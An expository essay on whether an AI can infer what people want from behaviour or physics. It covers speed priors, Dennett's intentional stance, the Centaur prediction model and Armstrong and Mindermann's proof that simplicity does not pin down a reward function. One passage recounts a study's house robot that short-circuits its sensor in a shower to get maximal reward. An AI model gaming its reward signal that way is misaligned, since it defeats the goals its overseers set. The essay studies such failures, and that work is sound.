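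The man's wife has none of these measurements, yet she predicts him well on rainy mornings. He takes the umbrella every time it rains, even though the molecules in his brain are arranged differently each day, so his choice on those mornings can't depend on the exact position of each molecule. It might on a morning when he is undecided, and then even a very good microphysical model could give only probabilities.

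### Running the simulation

Even if the AI had all the measurements, quantum mechanics means that using them would take a lot of computation. A group of $n$ particles that can each be in two states has $2^n$ joint states, and a full quantum description assigns a number to each joint state. Schmidhuber cites a physical limit of about $10^{51}$ operations per second for each kilogram of computer. At one operation per number, a one-kilogram computer running at that limit could update the description of about 169 such particles once a second, and a second kilogram would let it handle one more particle.

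A single protein can have thousands of atoms. Physicists and chemists use approximations to avoid most of the computation an exact simulation would need, and a quantum computer could in principle avoid much of it. But each approximation leaves something out. A model that treats a neuron as a small electrical circuit no longer tracks particles, so someone has to show that the circuit preserves whatever affects the person's choice.

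Hutter calls quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, computationally "a nightmare", and says this has no effect on its standing as the theory of all chemical processes. That is reasonable when the question is which theory is true. But the AI has to say something about the umbrella before the door closes, and a calculation that takes billions of years would not help, whatever it might reveal about the man.

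### A prior that charges for time

Solomonoff induction ignores running time altogether. A program that takes a trillion years gets the same weight as one of equal length that takes a second. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts both:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ in bits and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes to print the string $x$. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the score. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 20, and so does a 15-bit program that takes 32 steps.

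Schmidhuber turned this idea into a probability, the **speed prior**. His starting point is that the strings no program can print within time $t$ should have a total probability inversely proportional to $t$. He imagines a programmer who runs every program in phases, each with about twice the computing time of the one before. Since resources are limited, each phase is half as likely to happen as the last. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant with a simpler formula:

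$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over all programs that print $x$, and each gets its usual simplicity weight divided by its running time. If two models of the umbrella man have the same length and make the same predictions, and one runs a billion times faster, the faster one gets a billion times the weight. (Schmidhuber's original prior works out, up to a constant factor, as $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$, so it penalises length more heavily.)

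Suppose we record one choice per second over 80 years of a man's life, about 2.5 billion choices, and compare two invented programs that reproduce the record. The first simulates a deterministic universe particle by particle, finds the man and reads off what he does. By Hutter's figures, the laws and the man's location add little to its length, but it also needs instructions for recognising an umbrella in a cloud of atoms, which bring the total to 10 million bits. The second is a coarse model of the man's habits. It takes a billion bits and predicts so poorly that it needs a full bit of correction for every choice.

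| | Particle simulation | Model of habits |
|---|---|---|
| Program | $10^{7}$ bits | $10^{9}$ bits |
| Corrections | 0 | $2.5 \times 10^{9}$ bits |
| Total length | $10^{7}$ bits | $3.5 \times 10^{9}$ bits |
| Log of running time | $10^{26}$ | 50 |
| Length plus log of time | about $10^{26}$ | about $3.5 \times 10^{9}$ |

If we count only length, the simulation scores better than the habit model by about 3.5 billion bits. If we also count running time, it scores worse by about $10^{26}$ bits, even though the habit model predicts no better than a coin flip. The second figure assumes that the simulation keeps a full quantum description of at least the atoms in the man's brain, with one two-state particle per atom, which takes $2^{10^{26}}$ steps.

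The result depends on that assumption. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of running time, so if some approximation could reproduce the man's life in $10^{120}$ steps, running time would add only 399 bits and the simulation would again get more weight than the coarser models. No one has proved that such an approximation is impossible on ordinary computers. The speed prior therefore shifts weight decisively towards coarser models only where the particle simulation takes exponentially many steps. Elsewhere it decides between models of similar length. Real machines impose a much stricter time limit, since a program that misses the deadline contributes nothing to the prediction.

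Filan and colleagues also showed that a prior that penalises computation time can still predict well. Suppose a program can estimate the true odds in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the record's length. A predictor that uses their prior then does almost as well as one that knows the true odds. If the record follows a fixed rule that a program can compute in polynomial time, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. These guarantees apply to the umbrella man if a polynomial-time program can capture his habits, but not if only an exponentially slow simulation can. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, theirs is computable, but the known method in general takes doubly exponential time, so it is also impractical.

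### What the laws rule out

An AI that knows the laws, and roughly what kind of body the man has, can still rule out a great deal. Conservation of energy limits the work he can do in a day to the energy he has eaten and stored, and a day's food supplies about 10 million joules. He can't react to a cloud on the far side of town until light from it, or a forecast, has reached him. If he is on his doorstep now, he will be within about 12 metres of it in one second, because even the fastest sprinters don't cover much more than that. Knowing this saves about 40 bits compared with not knowing where on the Earth's surface he will be.

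The laws alone are equally consistent with the man taking the umbrella or leaving it. The handle is within his reach, and lifting half a kilogram by a metre takes about 5 joules. Both choices conserve energy and momentum, and both are well within his strength and speed. Combined with the complete state of the man and his surroundings, the laws might determine his choice, or at least its odds.

Hutter scores partial theories, those that cover only part of what someone observes, much as the two-part code does. Everything a theory fails to predict goes in a table. His example is the Sun-centred model of the solar system, which predicts the positions of planets and leaves the positions of cars to the table. "Humans follow the laws of physics" is also a partial theory. Over 1,000 mornings, it predicts none of the man's choices about the umbrella, so all 1,000 go in the table at one bit each. His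 wife's rule, that he takes the umbrella only when it is already raining, might take 50 bits to state and leaves the table empty.

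## An observer who predicts people atom by atom

The umbrella man's wife can predict him with a 50-bit rule, while a particle simulation of him would take more measurements and computing time than anyone has. Suppose an observer knew the laws of physics and the state of every particle in the street, and had a computer that finished any calculation instantly. It would predict every movement the man makes, but it might still not know what he wants.

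*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) defends the theory that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it really has them. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians predict Wall Street particle by particle and never need to think of anyone as wanting anything. People then seem to have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of observers who cannot predict behaviour from physics.

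### Three stances and a telephone call

In Dennett's physical stance, an observer predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. A cook who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner is using a modest version of it. Besides this stance and the intentional stance, Dennett describes a design stance, in which the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its designer meant it to. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and then the observer has to go back to physics.

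An observer taking the intentional stance works out what something ought to want and what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to learn. They then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. They start by assuming it is perfectly rational and lower that estimate as the evidence requires. With people, the observer first assumes they want survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and must explain where any more unusual desire came from.

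To answer Nozick, Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an ordinary person, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The person predicts that a car will stop on the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a vast number of interactions, including the car's braking at a junction five miles away, without which it would have hit another vehicle. The person knows nothing about the junction, so the person's correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian.

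An audience member in Oxford pointed out that a Martian who also simulated the person would foresee the prediction. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that something so cut off from the events on the road could produce a true sentence about them. This seems hasty, because the Martian could trace both the sounds in the kitchen and the car's route back to the husband's brain, and so explain why they go together.

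His example of a stockbroker is more convincing. The Martian predicts the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, including those of other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who doesn't see this has missed something true about the world. With unlimited computation, it could simulate all the alternatives and find that they lead to the same result. But it would then have a very long list of movements, which could be described much more briefly as orders for 500 shares.

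The Martian therefore has a reason to talk about what people want, even though it can predict their behavior without doing so. But having that reason doesn't mean it would get their wants right.

### Patterns that compete

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains the sense in which he thinks wants are real. He counts a pattern in data as real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every data point. He prints a grid of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars with some stray dots. "Ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes fewer than 900 bits unless there are very many exceptions. This is the two-part code again, with the bars as the law and the stray dots as the errors.

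He uses the Game of Life to move from dots to minds. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell is on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, stays as it is if exactly two were, and is off otherwise. These rules are enough to predict the grid perfectly. Someone could in principle build a computer inside the grid and program it to play chess against itself. An observer could then predict the grid either by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks or by working out White's best move. The chess method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. But an observer who only updated cells could predict the grid forever without realising that it contained a chess game.

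Almost anything will fit some story about wants. Dennett's example is the lectern in front of him, which stays put as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there. He rules it out because the story predicts nothing we didn't already expect. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asks for more, allowing talk of goals only where it brings together episodes that otherwise have little in common. The umbrella man could pass this test. If he also runs from the car to the door in a storm and waits under an awning, his wish to stay dry connects movements that are physically very different.

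But two different sets of wants can both pass such tests. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her well, though they fail on different occasions, and each observer attributes his errors to noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of his expected errors, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thinks there might be no deeper fact that makes one account right.

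The short-sighted man and the embarrassed man are harder to tell apart than the two versions of Ella, because they never act differently. Dennett mentions a similar case in a footnote, where two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its outputs are errors. He says there is no answer to which program it is really running.

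Ten years earlier he had called the problem of rival interpretations "practically negligible" for people, relying on a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated keys will both decode it into something sensible, and a human life is like a very long message. But a code-breaker recognises a sensible message because they already know the language, and someone inferring wants from behaviour likewise needs some idea of what a sensible set of wants looks like. The comparison also doesn't help choose between two sensible readings that agree almost everywhere, like those of the umbrella man.

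*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can interpret the system as having that pattern. This would at least give the Martian a rule for choosing between accounts of a person's wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, covered in the next section, is a reason to doubt that people would accept the shortest account.

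### The argument in steps

The case for saying that the Martian still lacks something goes like this:

1. The Martian's microphysical model has terms for particles, fields and forces, but no term for wanting.
2. To get from the model to a person's wants, the Martian must add a rule that says which wants go with which physical facts. Many such rules fit the person's movements equally well, because a rule that assigns different wants can also assign different mistakes.
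3. The movements are the same under all these rules, so no prediction of them, however accurate, favours one rule over another.
4. Choosing a rule therefore takes a criterion that the predictions do not contain.

A microphysical model has no term for what a person wants, but that would not matter much by itself. It has no term for temperature either, yet physicists define temperature through the motion of molecules, and nobody thinks they have left something out. But a bad definition of temperature soon conflicts with observation, because two objects that it counts as equally hot will exchange heat when they touch. A bad account of a person's wants will still fit their behavior as long as it comes with a matching account of their errors.

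The gap resembles one that David Hume described in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. "The man wants to stay dry" is a statement about what is the case, so Hume's point does not by itself show that physics can't reveal what people want. But calling it a mistake for the man to leave his umbrella behind means that he should have taken it, given what he wants, and a record of his movements doesn't show what he should have done. Since the observer has to work out the man's wants and mistakes together, a standard for identifying either one affects conclusions about the other.

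The person who overheard Mrs Gardner had such a standard from the start. The basic rule of the intentional stance is to attribute the beliefs and desires that the agent *ought* to have. The rule works well for most people most of the time, but the Martian could not have found it among the laws of physics.

In his essay *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth considers whether a system trained only to predict might pick up human values along the way. He asks whether a simulation of every molecule in some humans knows their values. In one sense it does, since the simulation contains whatever in those people makes them value what they do. But if knowing means being able to answer a question about their values, the simulation needs another program to find the answer among the molecules.

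In Leuenberger's account, such a program finds a particular mind in the history of the universe and extracts its state, and a utility function then gives the pleasure minus suffering in that state. He assumes that this function is simple, but leaves it undefined because his formulas work whatever it is. That is reasonable for his purposes, but a machine meant to help the umbrella man would need a definition.

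### Wants as physical facts

One objection is that physical facts determine what people want. Two people who were identical atom for atom and in identical surroundings would surely want the same things, so a complete physical model of a person must already contain their wants.

The objection is stronger than it may look, because the Martian can also observe the man's brain. The short-sighted man and the embarrassed man behave identically, but their brains presumably do not. On a grey morning, the short-sighted man pictures a dry walk to work, while the embarrassed man worries about what passers-by will think. An argument based only on outward movements leaves out this evidence.

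Another objection is that people already learn what someone wants using only a physical brain and the signals that reach it. The wife knows roughly what her husband wants, and he knows it better still. If nobody could learn wants from the physics of a brain, people could not learn them either. And if the Martian can copy the wife's brain, it is hard to see what she could know that the Martian could not find out.

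Armstrong, who has argued that humans might be unable to learn an alien species' theory of mind, has replied to both objections. He accepts that access to the brain makes the task easier, because people can label parts of it as, for example, a pleasure centre or a region that retrieves memories, but someone has to supply those labels. In his view, an account of a person's goals and irrationality contains strictly more information than the person's full behaviour, so unlabelled observations can never supply it. People can infer each other's goals because they share a theory of mind, which leads them to similar judgments about who is happy and who has failed. An AI would need someone to spell out that theory, show it where in the human brain the theory resides, or give it enough labelled examples. He thinks an AI with access to the brain could probably use fewer labels, but would still need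 some.

This seems right as a reply to the first objection. Suppose the Martian finds the wince in the embarrassed man's brain. The man may really want to avoid looking foolish, in which case he is right to leave the umbrella at home. Or the wince may be a fear that keeps him from staying dry and that he would gladly be rid of. The same neurons fit both descriptions, but his friend should give him different advice depending on which is true. To choose between them, the Martian has to know whether a feeling that a person would disown counts as part of what they want. It could simulate asking him, and the simulated man might say he knows the fear is silly. Taking his word is sensible, but this is another rule about which physical events to treat as evidence of wants, and people are sometimes wrong about themselves.

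Armstrong's reply is weaker against the objection about what people know. The wife's theory of mind is physically in her head, so the Martian could apply the criterion by running a copy of her and asking it what her husband wants. But nothing in physics implies that the Martian should use her verdicts and ignore those of, say, an economist who assumes that everyone is perfectly rational. A single instruction, "judge wants as people do", would supply much of what is missing, except where people disagree. The more defensible claim is therefore that someone must first tell the Martian what to look for. Saying that wants are unlearnable from a brain is too strong if it means that no amount of study could reveal them.

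There may also be facts about what people want, even though the Martian needs this help. There may be one correct rule connecting brain states with wants, just as there is a correct account of temperature, even if nobody can infer the rule from a list of particle positions. Armstrong's view that preferences are only ever interpretations goes further than his reply requires.

An observer who sees only behaviour is much worse at predicting an agent than the Martian, even when told what the agent wants. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer knows what an AI is trying to maximise, that the AI always chooses what it believes to be best, and that the AI is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have watched it. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and learns exactly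 how each affects patients. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

Bellot and colleagues write down two models of the world that the AI might have learned, both of which match everything anyone has observed. In one model, the second treatment works for 80 per cent of the new patients and the first for 20 per cent. In the other, the first works for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. So nobody can tell from the AI's record which treatment it will choose. In other cases the AI's behaviour does rule out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for this. The Martian avoids the problem because it can follow the physical process that produces the choice.

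### A test for mechanisms and goals

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes the question more precise by testing whether a goal helps to describe a thing's behaviour. It treats the physical and intentional stances as rival hypotheses and compares them by Bayes' rule. A "device" maps its inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" has a goal and mostly does whatever best achieves it.

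A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is very short, while describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

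The test gives the two hypotheses equal odds at the start. If $M_g(y)$ is the average probability that all the possible agents give to the observed actions $y$, and $M_d(y)$ is the average for all the possible devices, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y) = \frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y) + M_d(y)}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. It takes a wrong step at some fixed error rate and otherwise takes a best step towards the balloon. The test averages over all values of the error rate. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probability, so lower is better and a one-point lead multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

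| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for device |

The slow route to the balloon counts as strong evidence of a goal because the balloon is hard to reach, and simply reacting to walls would be unlikely to lead there. So the test can detect a goal even in behaviour that is far from perfect.

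In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for another. The device score is 64.49. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the agent score is 92.14, and the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. Orseau and colleagues then allow agents to change goals occasionally. The agent score falls to 30.30, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent. The triangle's moves were the same in both analyses, and only the assumption about how agents pursue goals changed. The researchers could not have determined from the moves alone which assumption to make.

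The distinction between agents and devices also weakens if the devices include every possible program and running time isn't penalised, because one of those programs computes what an agent would do and does it. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description, so the odds in favour of "agent" can never rise above a fixed limit, though the limit may be very high. A speed prior restores more of the difference by penalising devices for their running time. But the test doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for each goal's length. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's resources and background knowledge.

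Judged only on his three kinds of morning, the umbrella man would resemble the thermostat, because the rule "If it is raining, take the umbrella" is about as short as any description of his goals. A fuller record of his life would presumably show that he is an agent, but not whether he is short-sighted or embarrassed, because his actions are equally probable under both explanations.

### Ten million human choices

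Centaur, a model introduced by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, predicts a wide range of human behaviour without using physics. They made it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a data set that describes 160 psychology experiments in ordinary English and records 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. The experiments include gambling games, memory tests and planning problems. The extra training added only 0.15 per cent to the model's parameter count and took about five days on one graphics processor.

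Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. It gave the choices people made an average probability of about 64 per cent (as a geometric mean), compared with 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and 57 per cent for specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

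Centaur also did well on tasks that were not in its training data. One was a familiar planning game with flying carpets in place of spaceships, and another was a gambling game with three options, where the closest games in the data had two. It also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although the training data contained no such problems. To check that Centaur was not simply good at predicting anything, the team used a study of economic games, in which it was right about human players 64 per cent of the time but about an artificial player with matching statistics only 35 per cent of the time.

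Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that the participants came mainly from educated, industrialised Western populations. Binz told Whalen that other researchers still needed to validate the model. Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur is a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to being a unified model of behaviour, but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people think. The paper adds that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not they came from humans. The artificial player is some evidence against this, but only for a model already trained on people, because the same network might have learned to predict that player if the training data had included it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that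 a system that thinks and one that doesn't could score the same in a comparison of outputs.

Inferring what people want raises a different difficulty, which would remain even if Centaur worked exactly as a brain does. Many of the specialised models that Centaur outperformed have terms for what a person values. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people weigh gains against losses. Someone who chose models purely for predictive accuracy would choose Centaur and lose those terms.

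Binz and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether Centaur explores as people do. They had it play a game with two options that give uncertain rewards, where a player may choose the option that seems worse in order to learn more about it. Centaur scored an average of 54.12 and people 52.78. To compare how they explored, the researchers used each set of choices to estimate how much extra value the player seemed to place on information. Centaur's predictions did not include this number, so the researchers had to use a model of reward and information to estimate it, as they did for people.

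A player who picks the lower-paying option may want the information, have misremembered the payouts, or be bored and want the experiment to end. Centaur was trained only to give high probability to the choices people made, so its predictions don't distinguish common mistakes from common preferences.

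## A three-button machine and the proof that simplicity does not single out a reward

Centaur predicts people's choices without showing which of them were mistakes. Armstrong shows that the same problem arises with an imaginary machine, H, whose whole program takes a few sentences to state, so neither the complexity of people nor the difficulty of seeing inside a neural network explains it. H can press either of two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider can press a third, X. H begins by pressing B(0). If the outsider presses X, H switches to B(1), and if the outsider presses X again, H switches back. After a large number of turns, H shuts down.

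Armstrong considers three reward functions that could describe what H wants. R(0) counts presses of B(0), and R(1) counts presses of B(1). R(2) counts presses of B(0) when the outsider has pressed X an even number of times, and presses of B(1) when that number is odd. All three fit everything H does, but the outsider's press means something different under each.

| Reward function | What the outsider's press does to H | Human equivalent |
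|---|---|---|
| R(0) | Overrides what it wants | Coercive brain surgery |
| R(1) | Frees it to do what it wants | Release from annoying social obligations |
| R(2) | Changes what it wants | A change in what gives pleasure |

Suppose H runs for 100 turns and the outsider presses X once, after turn 60. H then presses B(0) 60 times and B(1) 40 times. Under R(0), H scores 40 points fewer than it would have if the outsider had not pressed X. Under R(1), it scores 40 points more, and under R(2), it scores 100 whatever the outsider does. Someone who wanted to help H should guard X in the first case, press it before the first turn in the second, and do nothing in the third. They couldn't work out which case they were in by rereading the program.

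A natural reaction is that H doesn't want anything. One reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, the original version of Armstrong's post, compared H to a pen with a button that retracts the tip, and said that the framework of rewards applied to neither. Armstrong asked what would make it apply, since many of people's less examined values also shift with considerations that may or may not be relevant. Another reader thought that H was less like a person than a thermostat is, and suggested studying chess programs with unusual goals, such as keeping both bishops. Armstrong answered that such a program might want to keep its bishops, or it might want to win but overrate bishops because of bad programming. He added that H was only an example and proved nothing. The pen comparison is a fair criticism of the example, but the proof applies to any policy, including a person's.

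### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage that behaviour can offer. The observer already knows the person's complete policy and how the environment responds to each action, and only has to find the planner and the reward function. Their first theorem has two parts:

1. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.
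2. For every planner $p$ and every policy $\pi$ that it can produce, there is a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

To prove the first part, let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The second part is true by the definition of "can produce". Armstrong and Mindermann call both proofs trivial, but the first part means that behaviour alone never rules out any reward function. The umbrella man might love getting soaked, or care only about the price of copper, and some planner would still produce exactly what he does each morning from that reward. His behaviour rules out only planners that could never produce his policy, such as one that outputs "always leave the umbrella" for every reward function.

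An assistant who can't tell what the man wants might still look for a course of action that is safe under every reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on how safe any course of action can be for a robot whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the highest possible reward reading. That reading may be false, but so may the reward it would get for leaving to bake cakes. When any kind of error is possible, the robot can't know what to do.

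Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's policy as a corrupted version of the best policy and carry the result over. For any policy $\pi$ that the assistant follows from a state $s$,

$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)(s)$$

where $\text{Reg}(\pi, R)(s)$ is the regret of $\pi$ if $R$ is the true reward function. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

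The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let $G$ be the largest possible regret, and take a reward function $R$ for which the best and worst policies differ in value by $G$. Call their values $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$, and suppose the assistant's policy has value $v$. If $R$ is the true reward function, the assistant's regret is $V_{\max} - v$. If $-R$ is the true reward function, the worst policy becomes the best, with value $-V_{\min}$, and the assistant's policy has value $-v$, so its regret is $v - V_{\min}$. The two regrets add up to $G$, so at least one is $G/2$ or more.

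Suppose we add snow to the umbrella man's three kinds of morning, and each of the four kinds comes once. If rewards run from −1 to 1, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, a wrong choice can lower the reward by 2 each morning, or by 8 in all. An assistant with any fixed plan risks losing all 8, because the true reward might be −1 for everything in the plan and 1 for every alternative. An assistant who tosses a coin each morning can expect to lose at most 4, and by the theorem no strategy can guarantee a lower limit on the expected loss.

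Results like this are known as "No Free Lunch" theorems, because no method does well on every possible problem. Neither team found its result surprising. Everitt and colleagues point out that if every kind of error is allowed, the observed reward gives no information about the true one. The usual remedy is a simplicity prior, so Armstrong and Mindermann then asked whether one would help here.

### Three pairs that fit and say nothing

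The pair that people would judge to be a reasonable account of someone's wants and errors is the **intended pair**. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it with **degenerate pairs**, which put the whole policy into the planner or into the reward function and so say nothing useful about what the person wants. They describe three:

- **The indifferent planner with a reward of zero**, $(p_\pi, 0)$. The planner outputs the policy $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.
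- **The greedy planner with a reward for doing what the policy does**, $(p_g, R_\pi)$. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. $R_\pi$ gives 1 for the action that the policy chooses and 0 for any other.
- **The anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward**, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the policy's own action now gets −1.

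The table applies these to the four mornings, on the assumption that the short-sighted pair is the intended one and that snow soaks the man as much as rain does. The intended rewards keep their earlier scale because dividing them all by 10 would not change any decision.

| Morning | What he does | Zero reward: take / leave | $R_\pi$: take / leave | $-R_\pi$: take / leave | Intended reward: take / leave |
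|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raining | Takes it | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1 / −10 |
| Snowing | Takes it | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1 / −10 |
| Grey | Leaves it | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / −8 |
| Clear | Leaves it | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 |

The greedy planner picks the 1 in every row and the anti-greedy planner picks the −1, so both reproduce the man's policy. The indifferent planner reproduces it because it contains a copy. The man loses nothing on any morning under the greedy and indifferent pairs, and exactly 1 every morning under the anti-greedy pair, so none of the three distinguishes his errors from his other choices. Only the intended pair does, with a loss of 7 on the grey morning.

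### How short the degenerate pairs are

Anyone with a compatible pair can turn it into a degenerate one by applying the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy, and then building a new pair from that policy. The new pair can be an indifferent planner that outputs the policy, with a zero reward, or the greedy planner with the reward function $R_\pi$. Flipping the signs of the greedy planner and $R_\pi$ gives another degenerate pair. These steps take little code in most programming languages. The greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions.

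One could still invent a language in which they are long. If the single symbol 0 stood for the intended pair and every other pair took an enormous program, simplicity would select the intended pair at once. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $L$ **c-reasonable** if

$$K_L(F_i(p,R)) - K_L(p,R) \le c$$

for every pair $(p,R)$. Here $K_L$ is Kolmogorov complexity in $L$, and $F_1$ to $F_4$ are the four conversions: three into the degenerate pairs, and one that reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small $c$ must be before a language counts as reasonable.

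Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the shortest compatible pair. This is because the shortest compatible pair, whatever it is, can be converted into any of the three by adding at most $c$ bits.

Proposition 8 states that the reverse of any compatible pair is within $c$ bits of the original. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The two minus signs cancel, so $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives $p(R)$, which is the person's policy. For the umbrella man, the reversed reward is 1 for carrying an umbrella and 10 for getting soaked. The reversed planner makes bad choices where the original made good ones, so under this reading he chooses well only on the grey morning.

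The minus signs might make the reversed pair a few bits longer, so a simplicity prior would lean towards the original, but this depends on notation. If a programmer records costs instead of rewards and writes planners that minimise them, the table of costs is $-R$ and the planner is $-p$, so the reversed pair is now the one that needs no extra signs.

### "Humans follow physics" as a planner and a reward

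Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss particle simulations, so applying their result to one goes beyond what they claim. The application is straightforward, though, because their propositions don't depend on how a program computes the policy. Suppose a program starts from a measured state of the man and his surroundings, applies the laws of physics to every particle, and reports whether the umbrella leaves the hall. If we make this program into a planner that ignores its reward function, and attach a reward of zero, we get the degenerate pair $(p_\pi, 0)$, which expresses "humans simply follow physics" as a planner-reward pair.

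An AI that settled on this pair would make no false predictions about the man's behaviour. It would go wrong only if it took the zero to mean that nothing matters to him, which the laws of physics don't imply. The reward is zero because the framework requires some reward function, and a constant zero is about the shortest. The same simulation gives the other two degenerate pairs. In one, the man wants to do whatever physics makes him do, and in the other, he wants to do anything else.

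These pairs make identical predictions, but an assistant that served their reward functions would behave very differently. Suppose it decides about the umbrella for him:

| Morning | What he does | Serving zero reward | Serving $R_\pi$ | Serving $-R_\pi$ | Serving the intended reward | Serving its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raining | Takes it | Either | Take | Leave | Take | Leave |
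| Snowing | Takes it | Either | Take | Leave | Take | Leave |
| Grey | Leaves it | Either | Leave | Take | Take | Leave |
| Clear | Leaves it | Either | Leave | Take | Leave | Take |

The assistant serving $R_\pi$ copies the man, including his mistake on grey mornings. The one serving $-R_\pi$ does the opposite of what he would do, so it corrects that mistake by accident and gets the other three mornings wrong.

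The differences matter more when the assistant controls more than an umbrella. With a reward of zero, it has no reason either to pull the man out of a river or to push him in. With $R_\pi$, he earns 1 at every step whether his house is comfortable or burning, as long as he does what he would do there, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the comfortable house. With $-R_\pi$, the assistant has a reason to stop him from doing anything he would otherwise do, such as eating dinner.

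How strongly a simplicity prior favours a degenerate pair depends on the lengths involved. The following figures are only illustrative. Suppose the shortest program for the man's policy takes 1,000 bits, the degenerate pair takes 1,020, and the intended pair takes 1,200. The prior odds are then

$$\frac{P(\text{degenerate pair})}{P(\text{intended pair})} = \frac{2^{-1020}}{2^{-1200}} = 2^{180}$$

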